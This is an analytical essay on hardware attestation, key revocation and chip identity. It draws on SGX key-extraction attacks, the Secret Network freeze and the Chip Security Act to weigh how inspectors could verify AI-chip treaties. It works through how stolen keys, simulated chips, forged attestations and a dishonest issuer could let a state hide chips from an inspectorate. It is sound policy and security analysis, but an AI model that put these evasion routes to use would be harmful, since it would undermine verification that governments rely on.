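Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits the "Buddy Tag", which Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, first proposed in the early 1990s. Because attaching identifiers to warheads raises concerns about safety and secrecy, each country would instead receive one separate token for each warhead it was allowed. When inspectors arrived at a site at short notice, the country would have to produce a token for every warhead there. Sensors in the tokens would show whether anyone had moved them to the site after the inspection was announced. A mismatch between the numbers of warheads and tokens would indicate a possible violation.

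A chip's pseudonym could serve as its token, but it would have no motion sensor. A dummy at the inspected site could pass the inspectors' request over a network to a real chip elsewhere and return its answer. Inspectors would see the same pseudonym twice only if they also visited the real chip's site in the same round. The count also leaves out any chip that doesn't attest, so it gives only the minimum number of keys an owner has. To check that an owner doesn't exceed a maximum, inspectors would need to look for chips that hadn't attested, much as they would look for warheads without tokens.

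The count also can't show which chip is missing. Suppose the inspectors see pseudonyms 8, 12 and 18 in the first round but only 2 and 4 in the second. They know that one key didn't sign, but not which of the first three pseudonyms it had, so they can't look up the chip's owner or trace where it went. If the northern site loses a chip and the southern site gains one, somebody may have moved the chip, or sold it and bought another. If one site loses a chip and gains another, its count doesn't change.

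An extracted key can also hide a missing chip. The owner could copy the key from a chip, ship the chip abroad and have a simulated chip attest in its place. The inspectors will see one pseudonym for that key, as they would if the chip were still there, unless the missing chip attests at another inspected site in the same round.

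## Whether stolen keys were in fact noticed and revoked

A stolen key can be revoked only after somebody notices the theft. Brickell and Li thought thefts would be discovered through the copying software that thieves distributed, but Ellison and Farrell called detecting theft an unsolved problem. The best evidence on who was right comes from Intel's SGX, which lets a program keep secrets from the owner of the computer it runs on. Intel attested SGX machines first with EPID and later with certificates, and researchers have extracted keys under both schemes.

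### How Intel's service checked attestations

Under EPID, a company that wanted to check an SGX machine sent the attestation to a web service at Intel, which returned a signed verdict. Intel used the private-key list, the signature list, and a third list of whole groups that verifiers should no longer trust.

Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, which accompanied the company's EPID software kit, gives the order of the checks:

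1. The verifier confirms that some member of the group made the signature.
2. It looks for the group on the group list, and stops if the group is there.
3. It tests the signature against the stolen keys. If one of them matches, it skips the signature list.
4. It checks the device's proofs against the signature list.
5. If the device used a named base, the verifier can also consult a blacklist of its own, for devices that it distrusts without having enough evidence to ask Intel to revoke them.

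Intel expected to revoke whole groups rarely, for reasons such as a leak of the issuing key, a critical flaw in the devices, or a signature revocation list so long that starting a new group was better. It would list a private key if, for example, the key appeared online. It would list a signature if the device's behaviour suggested a compromise, or if the device kept returning an identical signature for the same message, which correct EPID software never does. A careful thief would avoid publishing the key, behaving suspiciously or repeating signatures in this way.

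The service's main verdicts were:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The signature is valid and the machine is up to date | Check that the right program is running |
| Signature invalid | The signature fails the basic check | Reject |
| Group revoked | The whole group is on the group list | Reject |
| Key revoked | The key is on the private-key list | Reject |
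| Signature revoked | The key made a signature on the signature list | Reject |
| Signature list version mismatch | The device used an old signature list | Ask again with the current list |
| Group out of date | The signature is valid, but the machine lacks a security update | Decide for itself |

The last of these mattered most. As van Schaik, Seto and colleagues explain in *SoK*, a survey better known as SGX.Fail, Intel's group numbers identify a processor's design and the version of its microcode, which is its low-level firmware. After an update, the machine had to prove to Intel that it was genuine and up to date, and Intel then gave it a new EPID key that reflected its new status. This form of re-keying addressed the problem of telling a repaired chip from a thief, because somebody who had copied only the old attestation key presumably couldn't give that proof.

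Intel defined "Group out of date" as a valid signature from a machine that nobody had identified as compromised. This status did not revoke the key, and Intel left each company to decide whether to trust the signature. But a thief using an unreported key from an unpatched machine would get the same result as an honest owner who hadn't installed the update.

The company downloaded the signature list for the machine's group from Intel and passed it to the machine, which made its proofs and sent them back for Intel to check. Some groups had no list, so the service sent an empty reply, as Intel explained to a puzzled customer.

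Intel's *What Is the Purpose of Retrieving the Signature Revocation List (SigRL)* addresses another customer's worry that somebody could alter the list in transit, because the service sent it unsigned. Intel answered that any machine using an altered list would fail, because the service checked that the attestation covered the right list. A thief therefore couldn't escape revocation by substituting an empty list, and a verifier couldn't accept a revoked key by forgetting to update its copy. Having Intel do the checking gave this protection, but it also made everyone depend on Intel's judgement about when to distrust a machine.

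### The first extracted keys

In 2018, *Foreshadow* extracted SGX attestation keys and used them to forge arbitrary attestations. It estimated that the extracted keys affected millions of devices. According to the *Foreshadow* website, EPID's privacy makes the theft worse, because one compromised machine is enough to undermine trust in all of them.

That is right about a single theft, because a certificate would have limited the problem to one serial number. But the 2018 flaw was in the processors' design, so other people could have exploited it on other machines, and a verifier would have had to worry about those machines whether or not it could identify them.

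Later attacks exposed more keys. CacheOut, in 2020, had similar consequences to Foreshadow, according to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the SGX.Fail researchers' website. ÆPIC Leak, in 2022, again gave researchers the keys they needed to forge attestations, according to *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs*.

### Blu-ray keys from an out-of-date machine

The SGX.Fail study examined a service much like the film service that Brickell and Li had imagined. CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. Before CyberLink's server sent a computer the keys for decrypting discs, it requested an SGX attestation to ensure the keys would stay inside an enclave.

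Van Schaik and colleagues found that the server accepted machines with the verdict "group out of date". They took an attestation key from a computer that still had the flaw from 2018 and used it to forge an attestation. The server accepted it as genuine and sent them disc keys. They then played an unmodified disc with a different program, on a Linux computer that wasn't running SGX.

The experiment didn't test the tracing that Brickell and Li had imagined, because the researchers reported the problem to CyberLink themselves. It isn't clear that the tracing would have worked. The researchers advised CyberLink to divide its customers into small groups with different disc keys, so it could trace a pirated film to one group and revoke that group's key. This suggests that CyberLink wasn't yet giving out the different keys that tracing requires.

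Even a successful trace would have removed only one attestation key, and anyone with another unpatched machine of the same kind could have obtained a new key. CyberLink could have prevented this by refusing every out-of-date machine, but many of its customers were home users who would have had to install a firmware update by hand before watching a film. Some had older processors that could no longer reach fully trusted status. The researchers thought it likely that PowerDVD would go on accepting out-of-date machines.

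### Why updates took months

SGX updates were unusually hard to deliver. The processor derives its attestation keys before the operating system starts, so a microcode update that arrived with Windows came too late to change the machine's status, and the update had to be in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. Each manufacturer had to test it separately for each product, because a bad BIOS update can leave a machine unable to start.

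To find out how long this took, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and identified about 173,000 copies of microcode in them. In about 5,300 cases, the microcode was the first to fix one of six known SGX flaws on a particular device. The median delay after the flaw became public ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the middle manufacturer took 52 days.

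These figures probably make the manufacturers look better than they should. They count every product that could get a fix as having one by the end of the survey, and they measure when a fix became available, not when anybody installed it. For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier study which found that developers had fixed 78.8% of software vulnerabilities by the day of publication.

Intel later gave operating systems a way to update the trusted version number on machines that use certificates. In principle it could have built something similar for EPID, as the researchers recommended, so slow updates are not inherent to anonymous signatures. Slow updates still weaken any plan that relies on distrusting old firmware quickly, because the issuer must either wait for honest owners to update or shut them out.

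### How Secret Network froze registrations

A single stolen key could do much more damage on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private. Every computer that joined as a node received the same master key inside an SGX enclave. Anyone who extracted that key could read all the private transactions since the network began. *SGX.Fail*, Genkin and Garman's slides on the study, puts the cost of registering a node at less than a dollar, not counting the computer.

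ÆPIC Leak became public in August 2022, but Intel's service kept giving affected machines its top verdict for months. Van Schaik and colleagues bought one, registered it as a node and obtained the master key. They also extracted the machine's EPID key, though they hadn't needed it to join. The dates show how slowly the official response moved:

| Date | Days from publication | Event |
|---|---|---|
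| 5 December 2021 | 247 before | Researchers tell Intel about the flaw |
| 9 August 2022 | 0 | The researchers publish it |
| 1 October 2022 | 53 | Van Schaik and colleagues confirm that it affects Secret Network |
| 4 October 2022 | 56 | Secret Network stops all new registrations |
| 2 November 2022 | 85 | Secret Network readmits processor types without the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | 112 | Intel begins to demand the update from some machines |
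| January 2023 | about 5 months | Intel extends this to popular servers and desktops |
| 7 March 2023 | 210 | Intel's original deadline |

Intel had chosen a late deadline to give manufacturers time to prepare updates, and brought it forward only after the researchers contacted it. Genkin and Garman complained that a single attestation service "lumps everyone in the same boat", because some companies need Intel to reject unpatched machines at once while others need months to update theirs. Version 5 of the service, whose sample replies date from March 2023, let each company choose between Intel's early and standard data when a new update came out.

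Secret Network's developers carried out the freeze by cancelling their own account identifier with Intel's service, without using any of the EPID lists. New machines could then no longer get the verdict they needed to join the network. This shut out honest newcomers along with thieves, but it took effect three days after the researchers had confirmed the problem.

To reopen, the developers used the group number, the only thing an EPID signature reveals about its signer. This number reduces honest owners' privacy somewhat, but it depends on the processor's design and microcode, so they could admit the unaffected types and block the rest. Intel doesn't publish what the numbers mean, so the researchers had to work with Intel and Secret Network to get the right ones blocked.

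None of these measures could undo an earlier leak of the master key. Anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine before 4 October could still extract the key after the freeze. The developers estimated from registration records that about 4% of nodes might have been vulnerable, but a careful attacker could have avoided leaving such a record. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, there is no way to know for certain whether anyone had tried the attack before. The network eventually moved to a new master key, which protected only later transactions. SCRT Labs, the network's developer, said that users' money had never been at risk because the network relied on SGX only for privacy (The Block, *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability*, 2022).

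### What the key lists contributed

Intel doesn't seem to have published how many EPID keys or signatures it revoked. Its documentation explains the revocation lists but gives no total. Intel shut down the service that provided them in April 2025, so outsiders can no longer download the lists and count the entries. Some groups may have had long lists of revoked signatures. A count would also leave out thefts that nobody noticed.

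In each case above, the public learned of the theft because the people who extracted the key announced it. This is partly a selection effect, since criminals and intelligence agencies don't announce their thefts. Still, there is no public example of an SGX verifier detecting a stolen key from its signatures, and thefts could easily go unnoticed. CyberLink's server didn't recognise the attestation as forged, and Secret Network saw nothing wrong with the researchers' node, because the machine was genuine and Intel still vouched for it.

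The responses to these flaws applied to whole product lines. Intel issued updates and eventually marked unpatched groups as out of date, while Secret Network blocked processor types. Certificates would not have changed this. If 100,000 machines of one model share a flaw and thieves have extracted keys from 40 of them, the revocation manager has all 100,000 serial numbers but can't tell which 40 to revoke.

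Brickell and Li expected attackers to break chips one at a time, but for most of SGX's history, software flaws repeatedly put whole generations of processors at risk. As a result, there is little evidence of how well signature lists would work against isolated thefts. Those flaws do suggest that a quick way to distrust old firmware is a higher priority than a clever way to revoke a single key.

### Keys with serial numbers, 2025

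In September and October 2025, researchers announced two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that obtained the signing keys of individual Intel server processors. These processors used certificates, so each stolen key could be identified individually. Unlike the earlier software attacks, both attacks required physical access to the server. But they needed only about $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on such hardware.

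Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail, that they extracted keys from machines with Intel's highest trust rating. With a stolen key, they could forge attestations for SGX and for TDX, Intel's newer scheme for protecting whole virtual machines. One forgery contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's checks at the top level. A verifier that compared the measurements with the ones it expected would have caught that forgery, but a thief could write in the expected measurements.

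Knowing the processor's identity didn't help anyone notice the stolen keys. The forged attestations came with a real processor's certificate, so there was nothing to look up until someone suspected that processor. Once the researchers came forward, Intel could have revoked their keys by listing the serial numbers. Intel's public announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), doesn't mention revoking them.

#### What it meant for Nvidia's attestation

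Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any of the protection it was supposed to guarantee. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Nvidia's confidential mode relies on the server's main processor to protect the software that uses the GPU. Once they had forged the processor's attestation with the Intel keys they had extracted, the GPU's attestation no longer showed that the workload was protected.

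The GPU in this attack was genuine and its key was still inside it, so there was no stolen GPU key to revoke, only the Intel processor's certificate. A verifier might have noticed the deception if it had kept a record of which GPU belonged in which server, or if the same GPU had appeared in two servers at once. Both checks need identities that persist from one attestation to the next.

#### The vendors' response

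Intel said in its announcement that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD, whose protected virtual machines were also affected by TEE.fail, took the same view and planned no fix. Nvidia's confidential mode has a similar exclusion. These exclusions are defensible for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but they are a poor fit for applications where attestation is used because whoever has the machine isn't trusted.

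Intel also couldn't repeat its response to ÆPIC Leak. It has indicated that a microcode update can't repair the part of the processor responsible. If Intel declared the affected processors out of date, their owners would have no update to install, and several generations of working servers would permanently lose their trusted status.

### From lists of bad devices to lists of good ones

With no update on the way, the networks that depended on these processors became more selective about whom they admitted. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, every network that published a response either already required more than a valid attestation or began to. Secret Network had again stopped accepting new nodes, in an upgrade before WireTap became public. It drew up a list of known and trusted nodes and changed its master key as a precaution, though it had no evidence of theft outside the researchers'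 work.

Phala (2025), another network, announced on 30 September that it was abandoning SGX for TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. Four weeks later, TEE.fail showed that both had the same weakness. *WireTap and Battering RAM Risks*, a review by the security consultancy Hacken, reports that a third network, Oasis, considered itself unaffected. Its defences included a blacklist of processors that it could update as needed. Of these responses, the blacklist is the closest to ordinary revocation, and it too needs someone to identify the bad processor.

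Two newer schemes are meant to establish who has physical control of a machine. In Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider has a particular processor. They have to check processors one at a time, so the scheme is hard to extend to large numbers. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets a data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls the machine with a given identifier. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which invalidates statements about the old one. At the time of the survey, Intel had published the specification but not the tools.

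A verifier that can identify machines can keep a list of approved ones and reject a key stolen from any other machine, even if it never learns of the theft. A revocation list can't do this. An anonymous scheme could provide part of this protection by giving group keys only to inspected machines. But if a key were later stolen from one of those machines, the verifier would again have to work out which signatures to distrust.

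Relying on an approved list also means trusting the people who run the machines on it. Besides forging attestations, Chuang and colleagues obtained Secret Network's master key directly from a node, without using a stolen attestation key. An approved operator who did the same would keep producing true attestations from a real machine, so neither a serial number nor a signature list would reveal the theft.

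## What a treaty on AI chips would need to know about each chip

Secret Network responded to stolen keys by listing the machines it trusted. A treaty limiting AI training would probably start with a list too, because inspectors can't check a state's chips without some account of which chips it has. The dispute is over how much the list should contain. To enforce some rules, inspectors must be able to recognise individual chips, while for others they need to know only the chips' location, owners or number.

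### A register and a random sample

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed scheme for finding out whether anyone has used a large number of specialised AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. It has three parts:

1. Firmware on each chip keeps occasional evidence of what the chip is doing. At random moments it copies the part of the neural network in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and keeps a hash of the copy.
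2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. An inspector who finds a hash on a chip can demand proof of which run produced it, and check whether that run obeyed the rules.
3. Governments follow each chip from the factory to its owner, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The third part produces a directory that links each chip's unique number to its owner. Owners have to report sales and damage. Shavit thought this was feasible partly because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

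Inspectors pick chips from the directory at random, and the owner has to produce them. If an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, finishing a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days would take at least 3,800 of them, even at perfect efficiency. Each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, so about 95% of those 3,800 will have saved at least one. A chip picked at random then has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and inspecting about 63 chips every 30 days gives a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit puts the yearly total at 771. A run 13 times larger would require only 60 inspections a year, but one the size of the run that trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would require about 24,300.

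At the inspection, the inspector first checks that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, which shows that the owner hasn't secretly resold the chip. The inspector then reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit includes this physical check because he doesn't expect attestation alone to hold against a state with unlimited access to its own chips. He argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. WireTap and TEE.fail weaken that argument somewhat, because both attacks tapped the connection between the processor and its memory, which needn't leave a mark on the processor.

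This scheme depends heavily on identity, mostly the number burned into the chip, and less on remote reports. In one version, the chip stores its hashes until an inspector comes. In the other, it signs each hash and sends it to a trusted server. Shavit warns that in this second version, somebody who stole the chip's keys could fake its records.

### Schemes that ask for less

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists components that states could combine into a verification system. One is a registry of chip ownership and location, much like Shavit's directory, in which owners report to a central regulator what chips they have and where, and update the entry after a sale. Another is a registry of data centres, which might cover any site that uses more than a megawatt, roughly the power draw of 1,000 H100s. Inspectors could use it to find sites, but it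 would not list any chips. By the report's estimate, states could set up either registry in less than a year.

A more ambitious building block is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, a mechanism added to an accelerator that lets outsiders verify that the chip follows agreed rules while the rest of its work stays private. Manufacturers could build it into new chips, and inspectors could fit it to existing ones. A verifier might not need to know which chip produced a statement of compliance. It would need to know that a genuine chip produced it, and that every chip covered by the agreement produced one. The second condition is hard to check with unlinkable signatures, because one compliant chip could sign many statements to stand in for those missing from noncompliant chips.

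In a ping-based location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and the check doesn't show who is using the chip.

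Suppose a dealer in a permitted country buys 1,000 chips and smuggles out 999. If the signatures are unlinkable, the remaining chip can answer all 1,000 pings, and each answer correctly shows that a genuine chip is nearby. The dealer doesn't have to steal a key. Device certificates, or pseudonyms computed from one shared name, would show that all the answers came from the same chip.

| Mechanism | Chip's identity | Location | Owner | Total |
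|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's sampled inspections | Needed | Needed to reach the chip | Needed | Needed, to rule out secret stocks |
| Ownership and location registry | Useful for spotting duplicates | Needed | Needed | Follows from the entries |
| Data-centre registry | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Only a rough estimate from power use |
| FlexHEG | Needed only to find which chips haven't reported | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Needed |
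| Ping-based location check | Needed only to tell chips apart | Needed | Not needed | Needed, to notice absent chips |

In two of these rows, "identity" means something weaker than a permanent serial number. The verifier has to be sure that two reports came from two different chips, but it doesn't have to recognise either chip later.

### The American location bills

The United States may soon require some of this by law, though for export control and without a treaty. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. The first published version, *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) let an exporter use pings, on-site audits, or regular assurances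 from an American-headquartered company that it still controlled all the chips.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that extends the deadline to a year. She objects that it calls only for "periodic" audits, which needn't be unannounced, so an owner could rearrange things before the auditors arrive. An owner with advance notice could also show the same chips at two sites on different dates, unless the auditors compared serial numbers. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) offered in June would have the department first study which mechanisms could reveal that someone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip.

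The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). By 4 December 2026 the bill had not become law, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Such a tag could be a serial number, but knowing the country doesn't strictly require one.

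Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to go further. He wants advanced GPUs to need an operating licence, which somebody would verify before the chip could connect. A chip with an anonymous credential could prove that it had a current licence without revealing which chip it was.

### What China and Nvidia have objected to

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company's public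 position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

The fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the text rules out reading it as requiring kill switches. That answers the fear of remote shutdown, but not the concern about what a foreign government could learn from the location data. Critics also worry that a location function could give attackers a way into the systems that the chips run, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

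In July 2026, after a move to put the three bills into the defence package, Beijing objected again, denouncing the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Because China was reacting to controls that the US was imposing on it, these objections are poor evidence of what it would accept in a treaty that also let it inspect American chips. They also don't show whether it would prefer anonymous signatures.

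Nvidia's position has since changed considerably. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that the company opposed hardware trackers but developed software that can estimate a chip's location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips, but in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into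 China.

Three days before that hearing, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs ("neoclouds") would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool verifies the identity and location of a customer's GPUs for export compliance and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The owner installs a small program on each server, and Nvidia displays the fleet by site. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that the chips are still there.

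So for some owners, identification will soon be a condition of buying. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and didn't say whether American regulators would see the data outside of audits. Fleet Intelligence also relies on attestation that works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so many older chips can't provide it.

### When inspectors need a name

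A chip's serial number is most obviously useful when somebody finds the chip in the wrong place. Customs officers who open a smuggled server can read the number and look up the chip's last registered owner. This works even if the chip has always attested anonymously, because the number is on the chip itself. Identified attestations could help earlier, by showing that a particular chip had stopped reporting or had started reporting from somewhere else.

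Inspectors may also need to connect an old report with a chip that they can now examine. Device certificates make this easy, but the other designs can do it as well once the inspector has the chip. If chips use pseudonyms that change every round, the inspector can ask this one for its pseudonym in the current round and look for it among the reports. That reveals what the chip reported this time and nothing about earlier rounds. With EPID, the inspector can present the disputed signature as a list with one entry. A chip that made the signature can't prove otherwise. (Brickell and Li designed EPID for services that check customers' computers, so using it in this way is an extrapolation.)

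The advantage of certificates is clearer when the chip isn't present. An inspector with a false report and 100,000 declared chips has to decide which chip to ask for. A certificate identifies it immediately. Without one, the inspector needs an opener, or has to test the chips one by one and hope that the owner hasn't removed the one that produced the report.

Certificates also help prevent double counting between owners. Shavit worries that a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, and suggests that an international verifier treat all the owners as one. If inspectors visited the companies on different dates, a government could also lend the same chips to each company in turn. Serial numbers would expose this, as would pseudonyms under a shared name.

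If an inspector finds that someone has cut open a chip's package, EPID can revoke the chip even if the issuer never stored a signature from the factory. The inspector has the chip sign a message, and the revocation manager adds that signature to the revocation list, which also disables every copy of the key. This fails if the owner has destroyed the key inside the chip, and someone who had already copied the key would have good reason to do that.

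### What a log of names would reveal

A company might have 20,000 chips that each attest daily to a foreign inspectorate using certificates. If 16,000 of them restart within a few minutes of each other one night, that suggests they form a single cluster. If 500 go silent together on another day, they probably share a power supply or a cooling system. After a few such events involving different groups, the inspectorate can start to map the building's layout.

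If 3,000 chips that used to report from a commercial cloud site began reporting from a site beside an air base, an intelligence agency would want to know. If the certificates also listed firmware versions, as Intel's do, the agency could use them to pick targets for sabotage. If tenants can request attestations themselves, the requests may show which customer is using which machines.

Anonymous signatures would hide only some of this. The inspectorate could still count the 16,000 signatures that arrived after the restart and the 500 missing after the power cut, and it would know how many chips reported from each site. It could no longer recognise the 3,000 chips near the air base as the ones that had left the cloud site, although the matching numbers would be a strong hint.

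The reporting schedule may therefore matter as much as the kind of signature. If the company collected the attestations on its own premises and handed them over once a month in a shuffled batch, the inspectorate wouldn't learn about restarts or power cuts. With certificates, it could still follow individual chips from month to month. If a treaty has a register of who owns each chip and where it is, the owner has already disclosed most of what an identifier could add, so anonymous attestation protects much less than it would under an agreement that only limits the total.

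States could refuse to join if the rules required them to reveal too much. Shavit notes, based on the history of arms control, that the most stringent verification can make compliance less likely.

### Numbered missiles and covered warheads

Nuclear treaties have used unique identifiers for decades. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required them for missiles made for mobile launchers, which are much easier to move or hide than missiles in silos. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, extended them to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. The two sides exchanged data on where the weapons were and notified each other of changes. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, during which its inspectors could read the identifiers and compare them with the data.

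The two countries protected information about the warheads more carefully. New START inspectors could pick a deployed missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover them to hide their shape. If the host said an object on the missile wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing anything about its design. Inspectors would pass neutrons through the warhead onto a bank of detectors. Beforehand, the host would secretly load each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total, such as 1,000. The host would load 700 into a detector expected to record 300 neutrons, and 550 into one expected to record 450. Inspectors would see about 1,000 on every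 detector if the warhead were genuine, but a fake would leave some too high or too low.

By analogy with New START, a treaty would identify each chip by its serial number, which corresponds to the identifier on a missile, and keep the chip's computations secret. Anyone can buy many of these chips, so their physical design is hardly secret in the way a warhead's is. The closer match to the warhead is what the chip computes, including the model, the training data and the code. Shavit protects these similarly, by having the owner give inspectors only hashes of its training transcripts. The two sides then check the transcripts on an isolated cluster that both trust.

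The analogy has limits, though. New START's inspectors read identifiers on a few visits a year, whereas a chip that attests every day with a certificate leaves a continuous trail. Neither country would have let its mobile missiles broadcast their identifiers from the field, because an enemy that can find a missile can destroy it. A large data centre is much harder to hide than a mobile missile, so its location is less of a secret, but the movements of particular chips between civilian and military sites could still be sensitive. Each country also made and numbered its own missiles, while the number on an AI chip may come from a company in the rival country, which raises the separate problem of who controls the issuing key.

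### 100,000 declared chips and 50 stolen keys

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, each of which must attest to an international inspectorate once a month. The state extracts the keys from 50 chips and loads them into simulated chips at a declared site. It then secretly moves those 50 chips and 950 others to an undeclared site, where all 1,000 stop reporting. The inspectorate doesn't know that anything is wrong.

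If the chips make unlinkable signatures, the state can have the 99,000 remaining chips sign once each and the 50 simulated chips sign 20 times each, so that the inspectorate receives exactly 100,000 valid reports. The state could reach the same total without stolen keys by having 1,000 of the remaining chips report twice. The stolen keys are useful mainly because the state can also use them to sign false reports.

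With pseudonyms under one shared monthly name, repeated signatures no longer help the state. The inspectorate counts 99,000 pseudonyms from the remaining chips and 50 from the simulated ones, so it knows that 950 keys are missing, but not which ones. The state might say that the 950 chips are awaiting repair and offer 950 broken-looking ones for inspection. If these can still sign, the inspectors can have each one produce its pseudonym for the month. If a pseudonym is already on the list, that chip has already reported and the state is trying to count it twice.

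With device certificates the count is also 99,050, but the inspectorate has the serial numbers of the missing 950. The register shows who owned them and where they should be. If they all came from one delivery to one site, inspectors can start there.

| | Unlinkable signatures | Pseudonyms under one monthly name | Device certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that appear to report | 100,000 | 99,050 | 99,050 |
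| What the inspectorate knows about absent chips | Nothing | 950 keys are missing | The serial numbers of 950 chips |
| Do the 50 simulated chips stand out? | No | No | No |
| Can it follow honest chips from month to month? | No | No | Yes |

Next, an informant gives the inspectorate one false report made with one of the 50 keys. With certificates, the revocation manager lists the serial number, and the inspectorate can go through everything the key has signed and demand to see the chip. The count falls to 99,049, and the other 49 stolen keys keep working.

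With unlinkable signatures, the manager adds the report's signature to the revocation list, and the stolen key can't attest again. But the state can keep the total at 100,000 by having the other simulated chips report a few more times. Revocation therefore works as Brickell and Li intended but doesn't correct the inspectorate's count.

With monthly pseudonyms alone, the inspectorate can reject the false report but can't recognise the same key the following month. It could fix this by combining the pseudonyms with EPID's signature list. The count would then fall to 99,049 and stay there, and nobody could track an honest chip from one month to the next. The inspectorate still wouldn't know which chip the stolen key came from.

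The inspectorate is worse off if the state moves only the 50 chips whose keys it has extracted. The other 99,950 report normally and the 50 simulated chips report once each, so the count is 100,000 under every scheme. With certificates, all the expected serial numbers also appear. The inspectorate would have to detect the move by physical inspection, choosing serial numbers from the register and asking to see the chips. It could do this even if attestations were anonymous. Inspectors would also have to examine each package closely, since the state could engrave the right number on a dummy and put the stolen key inside.

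Inspecting 63 chips a month would probably catch a large training run, but it would have only about a 3% chance each month of selecting one of the 50 missing chips. Over a year, that chance would rise to about 32%. Inspectors would have to examine about 4,500 chips to have a 90% chance in a single round.

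## Who would control the lists, and whether the anonymity would hold

A state that controls the issuer can deceive an inspectorate without extracting any keys, because the issuer can make valid keys for chips that don't exist. Whoever controls the revocation lists can make genuine chips fail attestation by revoking their keys. Intel held both powers over EPID and had little to gain from using them against its own customers. Under a treaty, the issuer might be an American company whose chips are in Chinese data centres, or a Chinese company whose chips American inspectors are trying to count.

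### An issuer that invents chips

Brickell and Li acknowledge that the issuer can always add members of its own and sign in their names. It runs both sides of the enrolment itself, choosing a secret f and then certifying it. The resulting signatures are as valid as a real device's.

In the example with 100,000 declared chips, counting the pseudonyms under one monthly name showed that 950 keys were missing. If the state controlled the issuer, it could enrol 950 simulated chips, each with a new f, and bring the count back to 100,000. More generally, Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015) explain in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* that linking works only if the issuer is honest, since a dishonest one can supply a fresh credential for every signature.

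Device certificates don't prevent this either. The issuer could make a second certificate pairing a missing chip's identifier with a simulated chip's public key. The inspectorate would then see every identifier it expected.

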